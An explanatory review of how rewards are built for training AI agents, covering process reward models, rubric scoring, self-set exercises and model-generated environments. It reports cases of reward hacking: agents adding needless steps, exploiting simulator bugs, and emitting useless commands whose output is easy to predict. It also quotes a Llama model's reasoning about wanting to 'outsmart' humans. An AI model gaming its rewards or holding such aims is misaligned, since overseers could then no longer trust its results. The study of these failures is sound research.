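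### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, without scoring the intermediate steps of its reasoning. One rule checked the final answer and another checked the format. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labelling may be unreliable and people can't label enough steps. Finally, according to the company, a learned reward model "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

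These objections apply unevenly to agents, whose steps are easier to define than those in free-form reasoning but harder to judge. Each command or tool call is a natural unit. But while a line of algebra is right or wrong whatever comes after it, opening a file may be useful or pointless depending on what the agent does next. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also states that the correctness of an agent's action is often not clear-cut, so developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes.

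The objection about hacking also applies to learned models that score the final answer, and DeepSeek refused to use those for reasoning tasks too. It did use learned judges for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no program can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

*DeepSeek-R1* says process reward models "inevitably" lead to reward hacking, but its evidence doesn't establish that. It gives no figures for the failed attempts and cautions that they don't prove the method can't work. It also agrees with Lightman and colleagues that process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions. Errors in the scores matter more in training than in selection, because training changes the policy, which can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the same warning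 about training directly on step scores.

The way a method combines step scores can worsen the distortion. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards together. If every step scores 0.9, a ten-step solution receives 9 and an equally good five-step solution receives 4.5, so the agent can raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. When Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions, they multiplied the scores instead, which would give the ten-step solution 0.35 and the five-step solution 0.59.

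### Step scores without human labels

One way to replace the labellers is to finish the solution from each step many times and count how often the result is correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at DeepSeek, did this in *Math-Shepherd* about a year before *DeepSeek-R1* appeared.

A second model, the completer, writes *N* continuations from a given step. The step's "hard" label is 1 if any continuation reaches the known answer. Its "soft" label is the fraction that reach it, which directly estimates the value function for the completer's policy.

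The hard label can mark a mistake as good when the completer sometimes recovers from it. If the completer recovers 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of four continuations succeeds, and the mistake gets a good label, is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With eight continuations, it is 57%. When the researchers labelled 160 steps by hand, the hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time at *N* = 4, and less often as *N* grew.

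Wang and colleagues then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, using the step scores as rewards. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when an outcome reward model supplied the reward. On MATH it rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3%. Step scores therefore raised accuracy about two points more than outcome scores did.

Their results partly support DeepSeek's worry about fixed reward models. Before reinforcement learning, using the step scores to choose among the model's MATH solutions gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the step scores did worse than the majority vote, with 41.1% accuracy compared with 42.3%. The researchers think the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved policy.

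Another approach gets step scores out of an outcome reward model without any continuations. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines the reward for a whole answer *y* by comparing two language models, one in training (π) and one fixed reference (π_ref). Apart from a scaling constant, the reward is

log [π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)].

An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for it and a reference model's. Training raises this score for correct answers and lowers it for incorrect ones. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the score is a sum with one term per token. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, that token's term is log 2, or +0.69. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, the term is −1.10. Adding Math-Shepherd's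 step labels to the training brought no further improvement.

PRIME, a 2025 system, brought these implicit rewards into reinforcement learning. According to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, PRIME uses the per-token rewards to compute the advantages for each update. Since the reward model needs only right-or-wrong labels on whole answers, developers can keep training it on the policy's newest attempts. This helps keep the reward model from becoming outdated as the policy changes, but it takes more computing.

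*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that checks solutions. It rewards the checker only for correctly predicting whether the final answer is right, but the checker also gets better at finding bad steps. This works when the validity of the steps determines the outcome. These methods don't need people to rate steps, but someone still has to supply problems with known answers.

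### Partial credit from rubrics

Many tasks have no answer key, and others are so hard that every attempt fails. A rubric can supply a reward in both cases. A model reads the attempt, decides which criteria it meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used this approach to train models on medical and scientific questions. For the apostrophe bug, a rubric might give 1 point for reproducing the crash, 2 for finding the faulty function, 3 for handling both straight and curly apostrophes and 2 for leaving unrelated code alone. An attempt that meets only the first two criteria earns 3 of the 8 points, or 0.375. The model marks the attempt, but whoever wrote the rubric decided that finding the function is worth twice as much as reproducing the crash.

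*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a tool-using agent with 35 billion parameters, trained with a reward for complete success and a rubric score for partial completion. The designers apply the rubric score only to failed attempts, because successful ones already meet every criterion and would be rewarded twice for the same achievement. The rubric score lets the agent learn from differences between failures. The designers also assembled a set of 64 hard tasks on which the agent had nearly succeeded.

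Partial credit can also make a failure look better than it is. Suppose four attempts all fail, with rubric scores of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.217, so GRPO's formula gives the best failure an advantage of +1.73, the same as each success received in the earlier group with two successes in eight. This is useful guidance if the criteria measure real progress, but if they measure something that only looks like progress, training reinforces it as strongly as it would a finished repair.

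### Step rewards for tool-using agents in 2026

For agents that use tools, step rewards often come from a reference trajectory, a recorded sequence of tool calls that completes the task. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) describes its version of one such method, StepTool, which rewards a step if the chosen tool matches the reference or supports progress towards it. Step rewards can help because, according to an earlier finding cited in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), rewarding only the final outcome gives an agent too little information to improve its choice of tools. But they also depend on the judgement of the person or model that produced the reference, and an agent that finds a shorter route may earn less for its steps than one that copies the recorded route.

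*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses programs instead of opinions to judge steps. Each operation declares its allowed input and output types, and the system checks whether a step complies. This requires no labels, and there is no learned judge to exploit. The check still depends on the judgement of the programmers who write the declarations, and it covers only the structure they declared. For example, a calendar request can have a valid date, time and guest list but still invite the wrong people.

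The agent's own uncertainty can also supply a score. In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026), the reward for a tool call is

F1 × (1 + α) if the call reduced the model's uncertainty, and F1 otherwise.

F1 measures how well the final answer matches the correct one, and α sets the size of the bonus. With F1 = 0.8 and α = 0.5, a call that reduced uncertainty earns 1.2 and any other call earns 0.8. Because the reward is multiplied by F1, the agent earns nothing for becoming confident in a completely wrong answer, but the method also can't help when every attempt is completely wrong. People still supply the correct answers, and the designers decided that lower uncertainty counts as progress.

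When a model judges an agent's steps, someone still has to check its judgments. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) does this with human labels on the individual steps of tool-using agents, so people still rate steps to test the judge, even when they no longer do so during training.

The clearest measured gains come from Shrivastava and colleagues' ECHO, which doesn't rate steps. It keeps the usual reward of 1 or 0 from the final tests, but also trains the agent to predict what the terminal will print after each command. This is an additional training objective, not a reward, but it addresses the same shortage of information, because even a failed attempt contains file listings, error messages and test results from which the agent can learn how its commands work.

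The researchers trained on 8,770 tasks, using groups of 16 attempts at the same task. On 100 held-out tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 63.7% of the time with ECHO and 54.9% with GRPO alone. On TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark, ECHO raised its success rate from 2.70% to 5.17%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 5.17% to 10.79%. In 445 attempts, five at each of 89 tasks, the smaller model succeeded 23 times instead of 12. A third model, which had first imitated about 15,000 expert demonstrations, succeeded 35 times instead of 34. The gains on the held-out tasks are therefore more convincing than the doubling on the public benchmark, though all the results come from small models.

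Even this signal could distort the agent's behaviour. Shrivastava and colleagues tried several weights for the prediction objective and settled on 0.05. At 0.1 the agent's performance stalled or declined. At 0.2 some runs collapsed, and the agent issued commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

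## Does reward based on human judgement limit what an agent can discover?

Training reinforces whatever the raters score highly, so an agent's progress may depend on how much its raters understand. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents trained on human ratings usually can't discover strategies that the raters don't appreciate. David Silver played a central role in building AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton invented several of the main methods of reinforcement learning. Their essay reports no new experiments and draws its evidence from earlier systems.

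### The ceiling argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human raters score an action before anyone knows its consequences.
2. Training makes actions with high scores more likely and actions with low scores less likely.
3. Raters give low scores to strategies whose value they don't recognize, so training never reinforces those strategies.
4. Therefore, the agent's performance can't rise above the raters' understanding.

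Silver and Sutton call this kind of rating human prejudgement, and they say it "usually" leads to an "impenetrable ceiling".

Suppose an agent writes eight patches for the apostrophe bug, and a reviewer rates them before anyone uses them. Seven patches add a special rule for apostrophes, and she gives each of them 0.70. The eighth replaces the program's own text handling with a well-tested library, which would also prevent crashes that no customer has reported yet. She finds this excessive and gives it 0.69. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the library patch receives an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others receives +0.38. If the scores came from months of use and put the library patch slightly ahead of the other seven, which were still tied, it would receive +2.65 instead. When seven scores are equal and one differs, the size of the gap doesn't affect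 the advantages, so a small mistake that puts the library patch last lowers its advantage as much as a large one would.

The third premise needs a qualification because raters also make random errors, which tend to average out. If a reviewer prefers the better of two patches only 60% of the time, the better patch still earns more reward over many comparisons. The agent fails to learn a good strategy when its raters consistently undervalue that strategy. This does not establish a ceiling on the agent's overall performance, because raters may recognize many strategies that they could not have invented.

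### Reading the recipe and eating the cake

Silver and Sutton want to replace prejudgement with "grounded rewards", which measure the consequences of an action. A health assistant's reward might come from changes in a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's from a student's exam results.

A grounded reward can also come from a person. Silver and Sutton give the example of a user who reports whether a cake tasted good. This report is grounded because it describes a consequence of the agent's recipe, whereas an expert who reads the recipe and predicts a good cake is prejudging it. Their objection is therefore to people judging an action before seeing its consequences. A reviewer who approves a software patch today is prejudging it, but if she reports next month that her exports work, she is supplying a grounded reward.

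A grounded reward doesn't have to come from the real world either. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent searching for stronger materials could be rewarded based on measurements from a materials simulator. People would have to write that simulator, and the agent might find a material that only appears strong because of an error in it. Silver and Sutton also propose that users' feedback should adjust which measurements count, but *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* disputes that they know how to make such agents safe.

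### What AlphaGo Zero did without

AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

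This result is weaker evidence for the ceiling argument than it seems. AlphaGo imitated human games, but nobody rated its own moves, and both programs earned their reward by winning. The comparison therefore tests whether human examples make a good starting point, but doesn't show what human ratings would have done. Human examples did not hold AlphaGo to a human level either, since it beat the best human players. The two programs also differed in architecture, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reminded Sutton in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*.

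Chess is better evidence for the third premise. AlphaZero, a later program that applied the same approach to several games, gives up pieces for a better position and may not benefit from the sacrifice until much later. Sutton, who plays chess, told Patel that this surprised and impressed him. A human rater scoring one move at a time might well have marked some of those sacrifices as mistakes.

But people can learn from results too. Silver and Sutton note that AlphaZero's discoveries changed how people play chess and Go. A rater who had studied its games would probably give a similar sacrifice a higher score, so the limit on what an agent can discover can rise if raters learn the outcomes. The limit stays the same when developers collect ratings once, train a fixed reward model on them and never check its predictions against results.

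### How much did people contribute to AlphaProof?

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and that a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved a fourth. Their combined score matched that of a silver medallist.

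Silver and Sutton treat AlphaProof as a sign that the shift to learning from experience may already have begun. According to their essay, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

The peer-reviewed account, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* seven months after the essay and shows another large human contribution. AlphaProof found most of its proofs itself, but people supplied the problems on which its training was based. It was trained to prove about 80 million formal statements. A translator based on Gemini, Google's language model, produced these from problems in ordinary mathematical language, which numbered about 1 million according to a summary of the paper by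 DAIR.AI.

The translator did not have to be perfect, because a mistranslated problem may still be a well-defined statement whose proof Lean can check. The agent then gets a correct reward for solving a different problem from the one the human author intended. This does little harm in training, but it matters a lot to a mathematician who wants the original question answered.

| System | World and checker | Tasks | Examples to imitate | Human ratings as reward |
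|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Rules of Go | Win the game | Human games | None |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go | Win the game | None | None |
| AlphaProof | Lean | Statements from about 1 million human problems | About 100,000 human proofs | None |

People wrote the world and the checker in all three cases, so these systems show that an agent can learn without human ratings when a program can recognize success, but not that it can learn without human authors. They also don't show how much ratings would have limited the agent, because none of them used ratings. A direct test would train the same agent twice, once on experts' predictions and once on measured results, on tasks where experts are known to undervalue the best strategy. The comparisons of step labels with outcome labels in mathematics came close to this design, but the labellers could follow the solutions well enough to mark the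 mistakes in them.

When Patel mentioned that language models had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. He described the mathematical work as a form of computation or planning, and said that knowledge of the physical world has to come from experience. The same distinction applies to AlphaProof, whose hundred million proofs are experience of Lean. An agent can't learn from them whether a patient will recover or a customer will come back.

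### Recognizing what one could not produce

Judging is often easier than producing, and when it is, a rater can reward work beyond their own ability. Someone who could never plan a checkmate several moves ahead can still see that the game is over, and mathematicians can often follow a proof they would not have found. Uesato and colleagues offered a similar explanation for how their reward model learned to spot bad steps without training on step labels.

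Suppose an agent finds a valid proof in 5% of its attempts, and its rater can't find one but always recognizes one. The chance that 64 attempts include at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. The rater rewards the valid proofs, training makes similar ones more common, and the agent can move on to harder problems. This can continue until the rater can no longer tell a valid proof from one that is plausible but invalid. Training may then reward whatever sounds convincing.

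This reply to Silver and Sutton works best when the evidence of quality is in the work itself. A proof contains everything needed to check it, but even an excellent baker may be wrong about a cake recipe with an unfamiliar combination of ingredients until someone tastes the cake. A software patch is somewhere in between, because a reviewer can see from the code that it deletes customers but may have no way of knowing that many phones type a curly apostrophe.

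A fixed judge, human or not, can also fall behind an improving agent, as the automatic step scores in *Math-Shepherd* did.

### Sutton and Karpathy on where learning should start

In his interview with Patel, Sutton extended his criticism from human ratings to the human text that language models train on. He argued that a model trained to predict text learns what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel suggested that the text could still give an agent a useful prior, a set of initial beliefs that experience can correct. Sutton answered that a prior has to be a belief that can turn out true or false, and that predicting text provides no goal for judging whether an action is right or wrong.

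That objection is much weaker once reinforcement learning begins. Sutton accepts that people can supply prior knowledge to an agent that has a reward, because the reward allows the agent to check it. He also conceded to Patel that starting from human knowledge is not bad in principle. He argues against it from the history of the field. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he wrote that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. His explanation, which he called speculation, is that researchers become attached to the human knowledge they have put in. This argument concerns researchers' habits, not any property of a language model that would stop it from learning through experience.

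In *Animals vs Ghosts*, a response to the interview, Andrej Karpathy (2025), an early member of OpenAI, agreed with Sutton that language models depend on a finite supply of human text. He added that people also shape every later stage of training, including the mix of reinforcement learning environments. But he doubted that an agent could start from nothing, which he called the cold start problem. He argued that newborn animals don't start from nothing either. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has already prepared its brain. Developers can't repeat evolution, but they can give a model a starting point by training it on internet documents, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution".

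In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, a later interview, Karpathy described seeing this problem in an early OpenAI project in which agents used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. The agents pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and received reward too rarely to learn. He said developers now train computer-using agents successfully because they start from a language model.

A rough calculation shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose a task takes ten steps, with 50 possible commands at each step and only one that works. An agent choosing at random succeeds once in 50¹⁰, or about 100 quadrillion, attempts. A pretrained model that picks the right command 70% of the time succeeds in 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of its attempts, within the range that builders of environments consider useful. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because every game it played against itself had a winner,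 even when it played at random.

Patel challenged the comparison with evolution. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to pass on a way of learning more than a body of knowledge. Karpathy agreed that there must be some remarkable compression. He thinks training on text gives agents both knowledge and general problem-solving ability, and that the knowledge may hold them back, because they cope badly with situations unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove some of that knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". His concern is close to Sutton's worry about human bias, but Karpathy would still start from training on text and change what agents keep from it.

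Sutton and Karpathy also disagree about rewards that take years to arrive. Patel asked how an agent could learn to build a start-up if the reward came after a decade. Sutton answered that a value function would reward each step that made success look more likely. Karpathy did not find this answer particularly compelling, and he suspects that people handle such long projects by some means other than reinforcement learning.

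Silver and Sutton use the history of science to argue against inherited ideas. They write that an agent trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Moving beyond each theory required experiments. This is a good argument for testing beliefs against the world but a poor one for starting without them, because the physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics had learned it first.

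### Goals without a proof checker

Karpathy also objects that Go is too simple to stand in for reality, calling it "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe". The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and the result is beyond dispute. Lean offers similar certainty about proofs. Even within mathematics, the AlphaProof researchers acknowledged limits on other kinds of difficult problems (Nature Asia, 2025).

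Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning agents mastered closed problems with one precise reward but did not succeed on open-ended problems with many poorly defined rewards. However, they expect agents that act in the real world to have plenty of rewards available, and list dozens of possibilities, including costs, error rates, sales, exam results and likes.

Even with many measurements available, someone has to choose which of them represents the goal. A proof that Lean accepts is exactly what a user who asked for a proof wanted, but an exam result is only a proxy for learning Spanish, and somebody has to decide that it is good enough. A judgement made before the outcome is measured can also be a better reward than the measurement. For example, a reviewer can reject a patch that stops crashes by leaving customers out, while a reward based only on the number of crashes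 would favour it.

### What Ineffable Intelligence has announced

Silver is now trying to build the kind of agent that the essay describes. He left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge. According to the same article, some researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect much from such models.

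The company's plan goes further than removing human ratings. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the venture capital firm Sequoia, describes a "superlearner" that will use no pretraining or imitation. It is supposed to learn everything from basic movement to major intellectual discoveries through the consequences of its own actions, in "a world built to teach it". Without pretraining or imitation, the company would have to solve the cold start problem that Karpathy describes. Someone would also still have to build the world, and the announcement doesn't specify what it will contain or what will count as success in it.

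Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion for this plan in April, at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest seed round. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had added six people whom it calls cofounders, including three who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a system that played the video game StarCraft II. One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, has used AI to discover new learning algorithms and will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable. The company confirmed the appointments and declined to say more. Kahn's article, published on 7 September 2026, mentions no trained agent or experimental result, so outsiders can't yet assess the plan.

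Sutton has started a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. Sutton had also told Patel that nobody can teach an agent in advance about the particular people and circumstances it will meet. If he is right, an agent trained in a purpose-built world will have to keep learning after it leaves.

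## Can agents practise without people writing the tasks or the scores?

Researchers have tried to replace the people who write a training environment's tasks, world and score. The results are better than sceptics of synthetic data might expect, but people still supply something in every case. AlphaProof learned from statements derived from about a million problems written by people, and builders of training environments for office work often pay hundreds of dollars for one human-written task.

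### Exercises that a model sets itself

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on programming exercises that it invented and solved itself. A Python interpreter checked its work, much as Lean checked AlphaProof's.

The proposer receives a few earlier exercises and an instruction to write something different, then writes a short program and an input for it. Suppose the program doubles every apostrophe in a name and the input is O'Brien. The system runs the program twice and rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output, O''Brien, becomes the answer key, so nobody has to write one.

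The solver then gets one of three kinds of exercise, and the interpreter checks its answer. It may have to predict the output from the program and the input, or find an input that makes the program produce a given output. In the third kind, it has to write the program from a description and half of a set of examples, and the program must also work on the other half, which the solver isn't shown.

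The solver's reward for a correct answer is 1. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise.

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The reward is highest, at 0.875, for a single success. It falls to 0.125 for seven successes and is zero for eight or none. Almost impossible exercises earn little on average because the solver usually fails all eight attempts. If the solver's true success rate is *p*, the proposer's average reward with eight attempts is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸. This is 0.07 when *p* is 1%, 0.65 at 26%, which is about the maximum, and 0.10 at 90%. As the solver improves, old kinds of exercise become too easy to earn much, so the proposer gets more reward by writing harder ones.

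This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on programs. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of the same size and family trained on human-curated problems.

That comparison mixes different starting points, however. Among models that started from the same coding version, the best one trained on curated problems scored 44.3, clearly below the one trained on self-set exercises. Starting from the general version, training on self-set exercises gave 46.8, while training on 57,000 curated mathematics problems gave 48.6. Curated problems also gave a slightly better result with a Llama model, at 20.5 compared with 19.2. Self-set exercises can therefore compete with human ones where a program can check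 every answer, but they aren't consistently better.

The proposer's reward also matters less than its place in the design suggests. Training only the solver lowered the general model's average by 1.4 points. Removing the earlier exercises from the proposer's prompt lowered it by 3.0 points, perhaps because the new exercises were then less varied.

Zhao and colleagues describe several failures. They asked the proposer to build harder programs out of its earlier ones, but it often returned an earlier program's result unchanged, which added no difficulty. Drawing the example exercises from recent ones risked a collapse in training. Removing comments from the programs made the solver worse, possibly because hints in the comments had made some exercises solvable. The Llama model also occasionally produced disturbing reasoning, in one case about wanting to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent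 machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers don't report how often this happened, so it's unclear whether the training caused it. The interpreter checks answers, and nothing in the reward discouraged such text.

The "zero" in the name refers to the number of human-written training problems. People still wrote the model's pretraining text and code, the interpreter, the instructions to the proposer, the three kinds of exercise, the filters and both reward formulas. They also supplied one seed program, which returns its input unchanged, though the researchers say the model could have started without it.

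### Worlds that a model writes

To practise office work, an agent needs an environment that contains things such as customers, calendars and half-finished orders. A Python interpreter provides none of these, but language models can write them too.

*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theme for a small game-like world. A model expands the theme into a description of the goals, rules and rewards, and coding agents turn the description into a program, which they repair until it runs. Each world must then pass three checks. A simple agent tries it to find crashes, and a validator confirms that its levels have reachable goals. Finally, a weaker and a stronger model both play it. If the weaker one consistently scores higher, the researchers discard the world because its rewards probably don't measure skill. This last check would miss a flaw that the stronger model exploits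 better than the weaker one.

Of 100 themes, 65 led to worlds that passed all the checks, at an average cost of $4.12 per world. The success rate was 60% when a model wrote the theme alone, and having a person review and edit the theme raised this to 80%. The researchers kept 36 worlds and used them to compare ways of improving an agent, mostly by rewriting its prompt or its code. The best single method gained about 3 points across all 36 worlds, compared with 7 or 8 on a subset of six. The experiments did not test whether learning in the generated worlds carries over to other software.

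Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, did test transfer. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, their system used GPT-5 to invent 1,000 applications, such as shops and travel services, with ten tasks for each. It then wrote a database for each application, filled it with records, and wrote tools that let an agent read and change them. Each application, including its ten tasks, cost about 57 cents to generate.

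The worlds built at that price contain many faults. When two language models inspected 100 of them, one found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%. They judged that bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible to complete, respectively. The researchers traced 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the code did not handle, and another 14% to operations that broke the database's rules. During training, about 4% of attempts ran into an environment error.

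The system grades each attempt in two steps. A program compares the database before and after the attempt, and GPT-5 then uses this comparison and the agent's actions to judge whether the agent completed the task. With this combined grader, the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9% on a benchmark of tool calls, compared with 60.0% with the program alone and 55.5% with GPT-5 judging from the agent's actions alone. The scoring no longer relies on a human author, but it does rely on a model's judgement.

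*Agent World Model* keeps the state of its worlds in code. DreamGym, described in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), uses a second model instead. When the agent acts, this model reasons about the task, the action and the history so far, then writes the environment's reply. Stored experience helps keep the replies realistic, and the system generates new tasks as the agent improves. DreamGym is meant to avoid the cost of running real environments, and the paper reports consistent gains in synthetic settings and when agents move from simulated to real environments.

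Wang and colleagues compared coded environments with a simpler version of this idea, in which GPT-5 simulated the environment for the same tasks and tools. They also tested EnvScaler, which had generated 191 coded environments from existing tasks. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on three outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests tool calls, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real online services.

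| Additional training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 26.4% | 6.7% |
| Worlds played by GPT-5 | 52.5% | 31.3% | 6.2% |
| EnvScaler's coded worlds | 36.8% | 39.4% | 5.6% |
| *Agent World Model*'s coded worlds | 65.9% | 33.5% | 11.2% |

Practice in the coded worlds of *Agent World Model* improved all three scores, which is good evidence that skills learned in invented software can carry over. EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench but much worse on BFCLv3, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its starting tasks may have overlapped with τ²-bench. The gains from *Agent World Model* on BFCLv3 were mostly on easier tasks, with 26.7 points on those needing the fewest tool calls and only 1.1 on those needing the most. A smaller model became much worse when trained on only ten worlds, but improved greatly with 100 and even more with 526.

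People supplied the 100 names, the sequence of generation steps and the rules for acceptable tasks. One rule excluded tasks that require clicking through a page, so the agents never practised them.

### How a flaw in the world reaches the policy

Suppose a simulated calendar accepts invitations without a time zone, but the real one rejects them. An agent attempts a task 16 times in the simulation. In one attempt it leaves out the time zone and succeeds, while the other 15 fail for various reasons. GRPO gives the successful attempt an advantage of +3.87, and training makes all its actions more likely, including the omission. More practice won't correct the mistake in the same simulation, which will keep accepting such invitations. The problem may first appear when a real calendar rejects one.

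Errors in the other direction teach an agent to avoid something that works. If a bug makes the right tool crash, attempts that use it fail, and training pushes the agent towards other tools even when the real version works.

Environments run by code and environments simulated by a model tend to fail differently. A bug in code usually behaves the same way every time, so an agent can learn to exploit it, but a developer can also fix it permanently. A model may list a meeting again five steps after the agent deleted it. If each reply has a 98% chance of being right, about a third of attempts with 20 replies contain at least one false reply (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). Random mistakes mostly add noise, but if the model consistently handles refunds incorrectly, the agent will learn the same error.

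*Agent World Model* may contain a real example. Its tasks never called for the agent to refuse, and a reply that did not follow the required tool-call format ended the attempt with a reward of −1. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCLv3's hallucination tests fell from 76.4% to 70.8%. The paper gives the format rule as the likely cause, because it always encouraged tool use and penalized refusals. The 14-billion-parameter model showed no such drop, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

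### Learning from replies without a reward

Some methods need no score because they train the agent on the environment's replies. For example, if an agent enters a return date earlier than the departure date on a booking site, it can learn from the error message even if nobody grades the attempt.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with recordings of experts completing tasks. At each point in a recording, the agent proposes several alternatives to the expert's action, and the system carries them out and records what happens.

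The first trains the agent to predict the replies, by minimizing

prediction loss = −log P(reply | situation, action),

summed over all the records. This loss is small when the agent gives a high probability to the reply that actually came. Afterwards, the agent learns to imitate the experts in the usual way.

In the second method, self-reflection, the model compares the results of the two actions and explains why the expert's was better. If a shopper has a $20 budget and the agent chose a $30 shirt, the explanation might be that the shirt costs too much. The agent then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action. This assumes that the expert's choice was better, but the researchers found that comparing it with many alternatives sometimes included actions that would also have succeeded.

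Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments and with all three models tested, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, prediction raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 41.8% to 60.2%. In another WebShop test, an eighth of the expert recordings was enough to beat imitation of the full set. On three benchmarks with checkable rewards, agents trained first with either method also scored higher after reinforcement learning than agents that had first only imitated experts.

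A further comparison suggests that the replies themselves caused the improvement. When an 8-billion-parameter model explained the experts' actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, training on these explanations lowered its WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%. Training on explanations based on the observed results raised the score from 47.3% to 58.2%.

ECHO, the method that trains an agent to predict a terminal's output, uses the same kind of loss during reinforcement learning:

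total loss = GRPO loss + 0.05 × prediction loss.

ECHO's higher success rates could have come from some side effect of the extra training, so Shrivastava and colleagues checked whether the agents had learned how terminals behave. They measured how well each agent predicted the output of commands issued by a stronger model. On tasks like those in training, the typical probability that the 8-billion-parameter model gave to each correct token rose from about 75% to 93% with ECHO. GRPO alone made the agent better at the tasks but barely changed this probability.

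The researchers then removed the reward and trained their best 8-billion-parameter agent only on prediction. Its success rate rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 on a mixed set of terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 on a third set, where the output probably gave fewer clues about what to do next. For all three sets, they had to discard attempts with malformed commands, because training on those risked teaching the agent to predict the results of its own mistakes.

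These gains depend on scoring more than they appear to. The agent had already completed 500 steps of training with rewards. The researchers also report its best result at any point in the later training, and someone has to run the tests to find that point.

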